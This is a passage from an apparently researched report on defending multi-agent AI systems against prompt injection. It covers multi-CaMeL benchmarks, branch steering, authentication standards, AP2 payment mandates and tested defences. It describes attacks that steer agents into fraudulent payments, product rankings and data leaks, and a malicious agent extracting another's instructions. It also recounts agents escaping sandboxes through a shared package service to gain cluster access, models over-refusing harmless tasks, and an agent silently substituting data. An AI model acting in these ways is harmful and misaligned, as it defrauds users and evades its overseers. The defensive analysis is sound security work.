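| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. About nine attacks in 4,745 still succeeded, all by boundary laundering. For any one model, the difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to be conclusive, because zero successes in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it closes the route used by every remaining attack.

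The average of 12.9% also describes none of the models well. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were highly vulnerable without CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Flash Lite's low rate may be due more to incompetence than to caution, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

### How much useful work the agents lost

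The researchers measured the loss in completed tasks on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. In a typical AssetOpsBench task, agents must identify which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. The researchers left out 29 of the benchmark's 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

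| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

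Running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 24 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo and 22 on AssetOpsBench. Separating the channels lowered it by another 9 and 3 points, respectively. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this additional loss modest for the strongest models, and report that more capable models tend to lose less. But a company with no protection today would take both losses. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 would complete 66% of its tasks instead of 87%, and GPT-4.1 would complete 25% instead of 78%.

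Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. If a search result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can't. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for something similar, and its parent agent continued without detecting the substitution.

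Claude Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks. The researchers suggest that it was overcautious because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection attacks. They report that it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, which would limit its success rate to 46%, but they also report a 69% success rate without CaMeL. Both figures could be right if the researchers counted a task as refused when the model declined it at any level of protection, but they don't explain the discrepancy. On the remaining 45 tasks, its success rate fell from 91% to 84% with either form of CaMeL.

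A payment workflow would need security policies, but these figures are all for CaMeL without them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the original single-agent CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, turning on the policies cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 67% to 37.5%.

### Harmful steps that are already in the plan

Control-flow integrity restricts an attacker to the steps in the plan, but some of those steps may be harmful. An invoice-handling program might pay an invoice if the quarantined model classifies it as matching the purchase order, and otherwise ask an employee. Someone who can make a false invoice look like a match gets paid without adding a step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that Multi-CaMeL does not prevent it.

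*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in agents that operate websites with a mouse and keyboard. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases (87.8%) against a CaMeL-style agent, compared with 67 against an agent in which one model both read the pages and chose the actions. The results show that a fixed plan gives little protection when it already contains what the attacker wants, but the researchers built the test to expose this weakness, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. No attack succeeded when software also limited in advance which destinations and values each branch could use.

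### Gaps in the interpreter's records

CaMeL's guarantee depends on accurate labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases where the interpreter gets them wrong. Suppose a program marks a payment "approved" and changes it to "on hold" if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the payment stays "approved", and CaMeL labels that status as trusted even though an outsider's email decided it. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and has the same gap.

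Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program has inserted it into text. The orchestrator built its request to the notification agent this way, so the flaw could matter a great deal for handoffs. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to two of the criticisms in *The LLMbda Calculus* but not to this one. Their 0% attack success rate doesn't rule out this flaw, because planners that followed the instruction to use the variables would have given the interpreter nothing to reject.

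The other criticism concerns retries. The original CaMeL reruns failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track, and repeated failures can gradually reveal a secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying failed programs.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a programming language for agents, to remove such gaps. Every value in it has a label, and they proved, with a computer checking each step, that information can't escape the labels unless a program explicitly makes an exception, although whether a program finishes can still leak information. An agent written in the language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. Accurate provenance can't prevent this if the user has authorised the agent to act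 on the file. The agent has to check whether the request is genuine.

### Systems that aren't trees

The proof that multi-CaMeL works covers only trees, in which each agent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. If agents message one another as equals or share a memory, there may be no clear point at which software can separate instructions from data. Grok and Bankrbot communicated through public posts, and the attack in *AgentWorm* survived in files that agents reread at startup. Even in a tree, an agent that remembered earlier calls could carry untrusted text from one job into the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest extending their principle to these systems, so that information never becomes more trusted merely by passing between agents, but they haven't yet shown how to enforce it there.

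Labels that follow data everywhere can also make a system less useful. When a model combines several sources, software can't tell which of them influenced the output, so it has to attach all their labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how labels spread, without running any language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that handled sensitive data kept the "sensitive" label from then on. With five working agents and 4 sensitive tool calls out of 20, the share of tool calls labeled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through an orchestrator than in the best possible layout. Direct links between all the agents matched the best layout, but the number of links to monitor then grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. No layout stopped the spread completely. CaMeL labels individual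 values instead of whole agents, so labels should spread more slowly in it than in the simulation.

### The case for securing the whole system

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues present their attack as evidence for this view, although the two papers share an author, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The attack supports only part of the argument. Boundary laundering happens because text loses its provenance, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also expect trouble from agents that hold different private information, and from small disturbances that grow as they pass through a network. They are particularly concerned that agents could collude through messages hidden in ordinary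 text, which an observer might miss even after reading all of it. Multi-CaMeL wasn't designed to prevent such collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that many of these threats are predictions.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues draw on conventional computer security to argue for system-level protection. They propose that the system should not trust the model, just as an operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs. Software outside the model would check every action against an explicit policy, and the agent could reach its tools only through that software.

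In one reported incident, separate protections failed together without any outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which the agents used to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but the package service could make requests on their behalf, which made it, in effect, a confused deputy.

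Christodorescu and colleagues attribute this incident to protections that didn't cover the shared service. They argue against the broader conclusion that no outside software will contain a sufficiently capable model. Their explanation accounts for this incident, but it gives little assurance that engineers can find every such route in advance, and the researchers concede that complete protection is difficult to build.

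Their proposal also goes further than control-flow integrity, which relies on the planner to write a good program. If the planner gets the user's request wrong, the interpreter runs the wrong program exactly as written. An independent policy could still stop a harmful payment, but nobody has a reliable way to turn a user's wishes from ordinary language into exact rules.

Any such policy would need exceptions, because a company has to pay invoices that outsiders wrote. For example, an employee might confirm an account number by phone, and the software could then trust that number for that supplier's payments. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a digital signature from a known sender could help justify some exceptions. But they would not have the software trust a signed message automatically, because a signature shows only where the message came from.

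## What does authentication between agents prove, and what does it miss?

Agents can identify themselves to one another with the same kinds of cryptography that protect websites and company networks. This stops a stranger from posing as a company's procurement agent, but the real agent can still pass on a stranger's request.

Before acting on a message, an agent needs answers to four questions, and each requires different evidence. The table applies them to the 48,200-euro invoice.

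| Question | What can answer it | A satisfactory answer for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A credential tied to the sending program | The procurement agent sent the payment request |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | A signature on the message, or an encrypted connection | The amount and account number are the ones the procurement agent sent |
| May the sender ask for it? | An access token, checked against the company's rules | The procurement agent may request payments to suppliers |
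| Did the responsible person want it? | A mandate that the person signed, or a direct approval | An employee approved this payment to this account |

Strictly speaking, authentication covers only who sent a message, while authorisation covers whether the sender may have the action carried out. The general standards for agents address both, along with tampering. It is harder to establish what the responsible person wanted, and so far the main attempts to record this come from payment protocols.

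### Agent cards

An agent that uses the A2A standard publishes an agent card, a file that describes the agent's identity, skills, network address and authentication requirements. A company's procurement agent might fetch the card of a supplier's agent before asking about an order. The card lists the kinds of credential the supplier's agent accepts, such as an access token or a certificate.

The procurement agent has no reason to trust the supplier's agent when it fetches the card, so a forged card can do a lot of damage. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that someone who alters or replaces a card can send the caller to a different server or remove the requirement to authenticate. A2A therefore allows publishers to sign their cards. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the procedure, which version 1.0 of the standard fixed in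 detail:

1. The publisher's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with set rules for spacing and the order of fields, so that the same contents always produce the same text.
2. It signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature, along with the name of the key and the place to find its public half.
3. The caller's software puts the card it received into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the contents, the check fails.

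A successful check proves that the holder of the key signed this card. But anyone can create a key, so a fraudster can publish a correctly signed card for a supplier that doesn't exist. Ghumare stresses that the caller must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A card signed by Rimasauskas's Latvian company, which shared the real supplier's name, would have passed the check. The caller could have exposed it only by comparing its key with one the real supplier had provided earlier.

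In AG2's framework, signing cards and checking signatures are separate options that developers can turn on independently. Even a card with a valid signature can carry a prompt injection, because its descriptions go into the calling model's context like any other outside text.

The signature covers only the card, so the agents must authenticate later requests by other means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project for connecting agents, notes that A2A 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation. An agent can also pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval. As Ghumare explains, the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and the agent can't assume that a credential received for one step covers later messages.

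### Workload identity

A running agent also needs a way to prove which program it is. Companies already have this problem with ordinary software. Engineers call a running program a workload, and its proof of identity a workload identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating agents as workloads and reusing the existing standards. Its six authors work for companies that include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, which sells identity software.

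The most established of these standards is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives each program an identifier made up of its trust domain (roughly, the systems under one administration) and its own name within that domain. When the payment agent starts, a separate component gathers evidence about it, such as the platform it runs on, and checks that evidence against the company's policy. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the component issues a credential that ties the payment agent's identifier to a new cryptographic key.

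When the procurement agent contacts the payment agent, the two can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side presents its credential and proves that it holds the matching key. The credentials expire quickly, and software renews them while the programs still meet the policy. A thief who copies a credential has little time to use it, and a company can shut out an agent by refusing to renew its credential.

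Kasselman and colleagues contrast this with the static API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, often for a long time, and it doesn't identify the program using it. The long-lived token of Google's adk-bot account carried a similar risk.

Mutual TLS protects a message only as far as the other end of the connection. Large companies often route traffic through gateways that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the receiving agent may have authenticated the gateway rather than the original sender. If the sending agent also signs each message, the receiver can check who sent it.

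Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to credentials. The software around it holds them, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal a key. The instruction may still make the model write a harmful request, which the software then sends under the agent's real identity. In a standards mailing list discussion of the proposal, Bu (2026) argued that the component using the credentials should work in a narrower context under its own policy, which would still apply if prompt injection had manipulated the model. The policy provides that protection, and the credential only identifies which agent's policy to apply.

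Workload identity verifies a program and the machine it runs on, so it can't detect that an agent is following injected instructions. An email agent acting on a fraudster's message is still the approved program on the approved machine, so it qualifies for a new credential.

### Tokens that name a person and an agent

Agents usually act for someone, and the receiving agent may need to know for whom. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password, handles this with access tokens. A service checks the token before doing what the caller asks. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published an addition, token exchange (RFC 8693), that lets a program trade a token for a new one suited to the next step.

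RFC 8693 distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the person, so the service can't tell the agent's actions from the person's own. With delegation, the token names the person in a subject field and the agent in an actor field.

Suppose an accounts clerk starts the morning's invoice run:

1. The clerk signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token that names the clerk.
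2. The email agent sends the server this token together with its own credential. The server checks that the email agent may act for the clerk and issues a new token that names both.
3. The procurement agent receives the new token with the email agent's request and exchanges it for another that it can use with the payment agent.

| Handoff | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
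| Email agent to procurement agent | Accounts clerk | Email agent | None |
| Procurement agent to payment agent | Accounts clerk | Procurement agent | Email agent |

The server can reduce the permissions at each exchange, so the email agent's token might let it submit invoice details but not request a payment. An investigator can also use the list of actors to trace who delegated to whom.

This chain is of limited use for stopping an attack. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its access decision on the token's main contents, including the subject, and on the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. The payment agent's token shows that an agent which reads strangers' email took part, but a service that follows the standard can't use that fact to decide on access. The stranger who wrote the email doesn't appear in the chain, because it lists only programs that received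 authority from the server, and the stranger never requested any.

In the ServiceNow attack, a token naming both the administrator and the agent would have made the logs clearer. It would also have made it possible to enforce a rule against agents opening restricted tickets, even on an administrator's behalf. Without such a rule, the request would still have gone through, because the administrator was allowed to read the ticket.

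### Where the internet standards stand

Token exchange is a finished standard, but the IETF's work on agents is at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft becomes more significant when a working group adopts it, because the group then takes over the text, though the text may still change a great deal.

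The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has reached that stage. The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, has adopted it, and a working-group draft has replaced the July 2026 version. That version already described itself as a guide to combining existing standards, so companies can use most of its parts now.

Some of those parts are also unfinished. In June 2026, the group's document list, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, still listed its texts on architecture, identifiers, credentials and message signatures as drafts. At a July meeting, the group discussed whether the credentials draft was ready for its last round of comments, according to the IETF minutes.

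Other proposals are backed only by their authors. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026), who works for Anthropic, adapts the adopted framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token, so an outside service has to establish trust with the platform only once. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by Ni and Liu (2026), a draft from Huawei that was due to expire in September, discusses giving agents their own identities.

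### A correctly signed request for the wrong account

Suppose the company with three agents has set all of this up correctly. Shortly before a supplier's invoice for 48,200 euros falls due, a fraudster emails to say that the supplier has changed banks.

1. The email agent reads the message and asks the procurement agent to update the supplier's account number. Its software signs the request.
2. The procurement agent's software confirms that the email agent sent the request, that nobody has altered it, and that the email agent may submit supplier changes for the accounts clerk. The procurement agent updates the record.
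3. The invoice arrives and matches the purchase order, so the procurement agent requests payment. Its software signs this request too.
4. The payment agent's software confirms that the procurement agent sent the request, that nobody has altered it, and that the procurement agent may ask for payments. The money goes to the fraudster.

Every check in this example of boundary laundering gave a correct result. The false account number entered the workflow before any agent had signed anything, and the valid signatures then protected it from alteration.

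The company had no evidence about the account number itself. If the supplier had signed the number with a key it had given the company earlier, the procurement agent's software could have rejected the fraudster's version. The clerk could also have approved the account after calling the supplier. In both cases, someone who knows the fact vouches for it, and the agents only carry the evidence.

### AP2's signed mandates

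Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies this idea to online shopping. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. A shopping agent finds products and arranges the purchase, a merchant sells them, and a payment processor handles the merchant's payments. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The user reviews and approves the purchase on a screen called the "trusted surface", which no language model may run. Agents may perform the other four roles, but ordinary code must do all the verification.

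The user's approval takes the form of two mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised.

| Mandate | What it authorises | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Buying the specific items on the terms that the merchant signed | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | Paying for that same checkout by a particular method | The credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network |

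When the user is present, the merchant signs the checkout, which includes the items and the price. The shopping agent passes it to the trusted surface, where the user sees the final version and signs. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's signed checkout. If an agent changes the price or tries to use the payment mandate for a different purchase, the codes no longer match. The credential provider releases the means of payment only after checking the payment mandate, and the payment processor confirms that the mandate applies to this checkout.

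UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with a related shopping standard, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature. The signature on the mandate therefore also covers the merchant's signature, which makes it harder for either side to dispute the terms later.

AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The user signs "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a final purchase and contain the shopping agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that checkout. The merchant and the credential provider check both signatures and compare the purchase with the user's limits. A thief who steals the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key.

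Mandates are better evidence of a person's wishes than an access token that only permits payments. But an open mandate shows only that the purchase falls within its limits. A manipulated agent can still choose the worst pair of shoes under $100, and AP2 relies on these limits to cap the loss.

A compromised agent might get around that cap by using one open mandate for several purchases, each within the limit. AP2 forbids this but makes the shopping agent responsible for complying, even though the threat model treats that agent as untrusted. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

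AP2 in its current form would not secure the invoice workflow. Its specification does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it has no rules for the handoff between the procurement and payment agents. The company could still borrow the design by having the clerk sign a mandate that names the supplier's account, which the payment software would compare with the request. This would stop an agent from changing the account after the clerk signed. But if the clerk had copied the account number from the fraudster's email, the mandate would name the wrong account.

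### What "Whispers of Wealth" tested

In *Whispers of Wealth*, which first appeared in January, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping system built on the original version of AP2. The system's four agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A shopping agent dealt with the user, a merchant agent offered products, a credentials agent held the users' payment details, and a fourth agent processed payments. In every trial the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use and was present to approve the purchase.

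In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description to get the product ranked first. This worked in all 10 trials. The product clearly conflicted with the user's request in 6 of them, but it was partly relevant in the other 4, so the attack's effect there was harder to separate from ordinary ranking. In 10 trials without the attack, no irrelevant product came first.

In the other attack, a dishonest user tried to get the system to reveal someone else's details. The system revealed them in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt to in 3 more. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of full disclosure is wide, from about 3% to 56%.

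Debi and colleagues conclude that AP2 secures the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that leads to it. The ranking attack supports this, because the merchant didn't have to tamper with a signature. But the attack counted as successful if the product reached the top of the list, and the user still had to approve the cart, so the study shows manipulated advice, not an unauthorised payment. The same manipulation would be more dangerous if the user were away and nobody reviewed the choice. Even then, the merchant's software could refuse a product that conflicted with the user's wishes if the open mandate included those wishes as limits.

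The data leak has less to do with AP2's design. In a typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be somebody else and fetched that person's data without checking again. Debi and colleagues recommend an independent check, such as having software outside the model compare the request with the signed-in account. Their results come from one model, one shopping request and handwritten attacks, so they show that these failures can happen but give little indication of how often they would happen elsewhere.

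### AP2 since the study, and the card networks

The study tested mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 of AP2 instead has checkout and payment mandates, each in an open and a closed form. It also added support for purchases made while the user is absent, according to a notice from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. Google released this version when it donated AP2 to the association. The changes make it clearer what the user agreed to and which purchases the other parties must refuse, but none of them would stop a product description from influencing how a model ranks products.

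The FIDO Alliance set up two working groups in April 2026, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent, so AP2's mandates may change again as the groups combine Verifiable Intent with AP2.

The card industry is working on a separate scheme through EMVCo, which manages the EMV specifications for payment cards. EMVCo has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. As PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains, merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. The framework would give them access to that information.

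Both schemes are therefore meant to show what the person wanted, which a valid card number can't do. AP2 specifies the signed records and who must check each one, and it works with various means of payment. EMVCo's framework is only for cards and is still a draft, but it comes from the body whose specifications card issuers and merchants already use. Neither would help much if the consumer's instructions were vague. A bank that sees permission to buy "shoes under $100" can refuse a $300 payment but can't tell whether an injection made the agent choose that pair.

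### When the identified agent is the attacker

In the attacks described so far, the attacker supplied text to honest agents, but an attacker can also control one of the agents. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which one agent contacts another for help and the second agent uses the conversation to manipulate the first.

The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that it consulted over A2A. When the user asked for market news, the financial assistant passed the request on, and the research assistant sent messages of its own before answering. In one demonstration, these messages looked like requests for clarification, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In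 the other, the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not requested. The user received the news summary as expected, and an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden the rest of the exchange.

Authentication wouldn't have prevented either result. The financial assistant had contacted the agent it meant to contact, and the messages came from that agent. Unlike a planted email, a malicious agent can adjust its approach over several turns in response to what the victim writes.

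The attack works only if the victim first connects to the malicious agent and the two can exchange several messages within one task. The share purchase also required the attacker to know about the victim's buying tool, and it went through because no check outside the model required the user to confirm it. The danger is lower when one administrator controls all the agents than when they belong to different companies, as when a procurement agent consults a supplier's agent about a delivery. Palo Alto Networks had not seen the attack in real use and found no flaw in A2A itself. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but the researchers published no success rate.

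They recommend signed agent cards but acknowledge that these can't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. They consider it most effective to have the user confirm the action through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. For the share purchase, this would have added the missing check by letting the user, the only person who knew whether they wanted the trade, confirm or reject it.

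### Why identity still matters

Authentication is still useful despite these limits. Without it, an attacker wouldn't need to inject anything, because any program that could reach the payment agent could claim to be the procurement agent. Signed credentials prevent this simple impersonation, so the attacker has to work through an agent that the company has already approved. The company can then concentrate its other defences on the approved agents.

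Authorisation also depends on identity. The payment agent's software can't accept requests from the procurement agent and refuse those from the email agent unless it can tell the two agents apart.

A company can withdraw an agent's access only if it can recognise that agent. After the Grok theft, Bankr could block Grok's replies because Bankrbot could identify the account that posted them. Short-lived credentials make withdrawing access easier inside a company, because an agent that starts to behave strangely loses access when its credential expires. But payments the agent has already requested will have gone through, so revocation is better at limiting a continuing attack than at preventing a single large theft.

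Identity also helps settle who is responsible after something goes wrong. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argues that trade between agents needs a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind a transaction, and calls for cryptographic proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence in a dispute, because together they record what the user approved and what each party received. A merchant that altered an order, or a wallet that paid without a valid mandate, would struggle to deny it.

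Such records can also point to the wrong person. In the invoice fraud, the token names the accounts clerk as the person represented, although the clerk only started the morning's run and may never have seen the new account number. If the company wants to hold someone responsible for the new account, it needs to record that person's approval of it.

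## Which defences at the handoff have been tested, and what do they cost?

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report that four ordinary defences together cut the share of attacks that succeeded against a team of six agents from 31.2% to 4.2%. The four were signing messages, cleaning the text passed between agents, limiting each agent's tools and watching for unusual communication. Each defence stops only some attacks, and none can establish whether a supplier has changed banks.

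### Four defences on one team of agents

The six agents analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that retrieved companies' regulatory filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy attacked the system through 14 routes, with 50 attack texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. At first, the only protection was an instruction in each agent's prompt to reject unauthorised requests. With that protection alone, four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack.

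The table gives the attack success rate for each group of routes.

| Defence | Typed by the user | Hidden in tool results | Sent between agents | Aimed at the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
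| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The figures therefore describe the weakest of three old models on each route. They had refined the attack texts to get past the agents' prompts but didn't adapt them to the four defences, so a determined attacker might exceed the overall success rate of 4.2%. That rate also doesn't match the table, whose last row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes in each group. The first row, weighted the same way, does average the reported 31.2%.

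### Signed messages from a compromised sender

In Paul and Nandy's system, each message carries a signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. The recipient quarantines unsigned messages. An attacker who inserts a message into the channel between agents has no valid key to sign it with, so the recipient never processes the message. The defence assumes that the agents holding the keys can be trusted.

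Signing alone can't explain the fall in the average attack success rate from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, which fills an agent's context with long messages, succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average would still have been 7%. One of the three routes starts from a compromised agent, whose software would normally sign whatever it sent. The test messages may have lacked valid signatures, in which case the result measures resistance to forgery.

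In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) tested dishonest senders with 712 false messages between agents, such as claims that software tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. A check of the signature alone accepted 643 of them (90.3%), because a false message can still carry a valid signature.

Ghosh's alternative attaches evidence to each claim. A separate service records the agents' tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agents can't edit, and the recipient compares the claim with the relevant entries. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the recipient treats the claim as unproven. This system accepted 10 of the 712 false messages. All ten cited a real event that a later event had invalidated, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code.

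The check takes about a millisecond, but the company has to run the logging service and keep it out of the agents' reach. Of 83 honest messages, the system accepted 69 in full, marked 12 as not fully proven and rejected 2. Ghosh designed both the system and the test, so an independent attacker might find more gaps. In the invoice workflow, such a log could prove that a new account number came from an email, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

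Signed provenance labels have a similar weakness. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested software that labels material decoded from outside files as untrusted and stops it from triggering sensitive actions. When the software relied on the label an agent presented, a compromised agent got through with a genuine "trusted" label taken from unrelated data. The software blocked the same request when it checked its own record of what had entered the agent's context, but agents could then complete only 67% of legitimate tasks. Completion rose to 100% when the system allowed exceptions for specific material and logged each one for audit, though the safety of those exceptions depends on the process for granting them.

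### Cleaning text and checking actions

Paul and Nandy placed a filter at the boundary of every agent. It checked that each message had the expected structure, used a small classifier to look for instructions among the data, and limited the message's length. The success rate of attacks hidden in tool results fell from 43% to 9.5%. The filter also checked messages between agents, but attacks in those messages still succeeded 31% of the time, and Paul and Nandy don't explain why.

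The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate messages. That sounds low, but their example workflow passes 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is

$$1-(1-0.023)^{15}\approx 29\%.$$

All four defences together added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could cost a company far more than that delay, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations leave them out.

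Filters that look for instructions can also miss plain false statements, such as an email announcing new bank details. Some newer filters check the agent's proposed action as well as the text it reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that compares each tool call with what the user asked for. In July 2026, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With the classifier on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Little of this result was due to the classifier, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model. In a separate test, Apollo Research designed attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Neither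 test involved handoffs between agents.

### Limiting tools by role

Limiting an agent's tools makes some actions impossible, whatever text the agent has read. In Paul and Nandy's system, a gateway outside the model let the retrieval agent search documents but not run code. They report that this stopped every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role. Attacks hidden in tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. A payment agent, for example, has to be able to pay, so limiting its tools by role can't protect it from a false invoice.

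Finer rules can restrict how an agent uses a permitted tool, for example by limiting payments to certain accounts. Progent enforces such rules by checking every tool call against a written policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark with a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, so a stronger one might succeed more often. Progent can also have a language model write the policy, which gives an attacker another model to influence.

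Such rules mostly take work to write and update. Systems that also track where data came from need more computation to run. Narisetty and colleagues cite a figure showing that the original CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that multi-CaMeL, which extends CaMeL to several agents, stopped the few attacks that got past agents protected separately.

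### Looking for unusual communication

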